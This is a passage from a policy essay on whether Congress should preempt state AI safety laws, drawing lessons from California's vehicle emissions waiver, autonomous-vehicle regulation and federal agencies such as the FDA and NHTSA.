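OpenAI is already taking the position that Fu and Phillips-Robins would expect. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, uses the term "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for a strategy in which states copy one another until Congress passes a national standard. He supports published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, but warns states against going much beyond them. He wants them to experiment on other subjects, such as youth protection and electricity.

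One weakness of the historical method is that most of its examples are cases in which Congress eventually acted. AVs are a counterexample, because state rules multiplied and the industry spent nine years asking for a national law that Congress has not passed. The conditions are therefore a better guide to when preemption is possible than to when it will happen. For the same reason, Vermont is weak evidence that Congress can respond quickly when a state goes too far.

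### California's emissions waiver

Vehicle emissions law is a compromise between one national rule and fifty state rules. In the early 1960s California set the country's first limits on car emissions because of smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits and then argued that California was a special case. They began asking for national standards only when other states, including New York and Pennsylvania, considered limits. Congress authorized federal limits in 1965. Two years later it overrode state limits but let California apply for a waiver to keep setting its own. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry could tolerate two standards but no more.

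The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to grant California a waiver to set its own vehicle emission standards unless the agency makes particular findings, for example that the state does not need those standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions." Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's limits but not to set their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards, the federal one and California's, and a stricter rule can spread if other states like the results.

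The compromise has lasted nearly sixty years but is now under threat. In 2025, after lobbying by Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers, Congress revoked California's authority to ban sales of new gasoline cars after 2035. California's challenge to that decision is still pending. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009, under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate vote to repeal a federal regulation with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. California sued, arguing that a waiver is not a regulation.

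On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the EPA's plan and accused the agency of "gamesmanship" (Shepardson, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, 2026). The administration appealed on September 15 (Shepardson, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*, 2026). The Senate did not hold the votes it had expected that month and has effectively run out of time. On November 4, John Thune and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn Howell's ruling (Shepardson, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, 2026). Politicians' views on state power often depend on what the state wants to do with it. Tom Cotton, one of the Republicans who made the request, had co-sponsored Dianne Feinstein's bill to protect local control over drones in 2017.

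The waiver seems to have worked best while California wanted gasoline cars to pollute less. Carmakers fought harder when the state wanted to end sales of those cars. The compromise also relies on the EPA, so a hostile administration can attack it. Congress could copy it for AI by letting one state add duties to the federal ones and letting other states adopt them. The Illinois audit would be a good candidate. To avoid fights like those over the EPA's role, Congress could list the permitted additions in the statute instead of having an agency approve them.

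### How AI differs from cars and drones

A carmaker can build one version of a car for California and another for everyone else, and Waymo can follow California's permit rules in California alone. A frontier developer normally trains one model for every state. The three state laws also cover any developer whose models are available to people in those states. A state that dictated how to train a model could in effect set the rule for voters in other states. A developer could withdraw from the strict state, but the markets in California, New York and Illinois are too large to give up easily.

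This difference strengthens the case for federal control over training and release. It does little to support the case against state disclosure laws, because one published framework can satisfy several states and anyone in Texas can read it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objects in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state AI laws can burden out-of-state developers while bringing unclear benefits to the state itself. The benefits of frontier safety laws mostly reach other states too. If an audit in Illinois uncovers a weakness that could lead to a cyberattack, the whole country is safer.

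The harms may also be national. When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, she and the regulator that had let the car onto the road were both in Arizona. A model that helped someone make a pathogen could kill people in states that had no say in how its developer worked. The economic test therefore favors a federal safety rule, because only the federal government answers to everyone at risk. That supports a federal floor, which would protect people from lax states, but not necessarily a ceiling, because a stricter state would impose costs on other states without exposing them to more danger. Lehane argues that states lack the classified access and technical staff to judge national security risks, which is a better reason for limiting them.

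Federal expertise in AI is also new. The FAA and NHTSA have been regulating for more than half a century, the FDA employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility. The federal AI testing center, CAISI, is far smaller. This weakens the argument for central expertise today, and a court weighing a new agency's views on preemption would lack the kind of long record the Supreme Court consulted in *Wyeth*. States are hardly better prepared, and federal agencies will find it easier than states to hire specialists. It makes sense to build federal capacity before relying on it to replace state rules.

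A strong central regulator can be too cautious. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics blame both the FDA and the nuclear commission for slowing innovation more than safety requires. Companies that want a single AI regulator could see it delay every release, and they would have no friendlier state to move to. Uber had that option when it left San Francisco for Arizona.

AI also changes faster than vehicles do. NHTSA can spend years on a standard for car brakes because they change little in that time, but an AI test designed this year may be useless for next year's models. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that the number of models above the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This pace is a reason for Congress to keep technical details out of statutes and to avoid permanently banning state rules, since it may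 not revisit the ban for decades.

States can also fall behind the technology. The RAISE Act's duties begin about a year and a half after New York's legislature first passed it. The frontier laws partly avoid this problem by letting each developer write its own safety framework and requiring the developer to keep it up to date. Mandatory state standards like those California is planning would go out of date faster, and several states would have to keep revising them at once. The speed of change is therefore a reason for states to require information from developers rather than prescribe methods.
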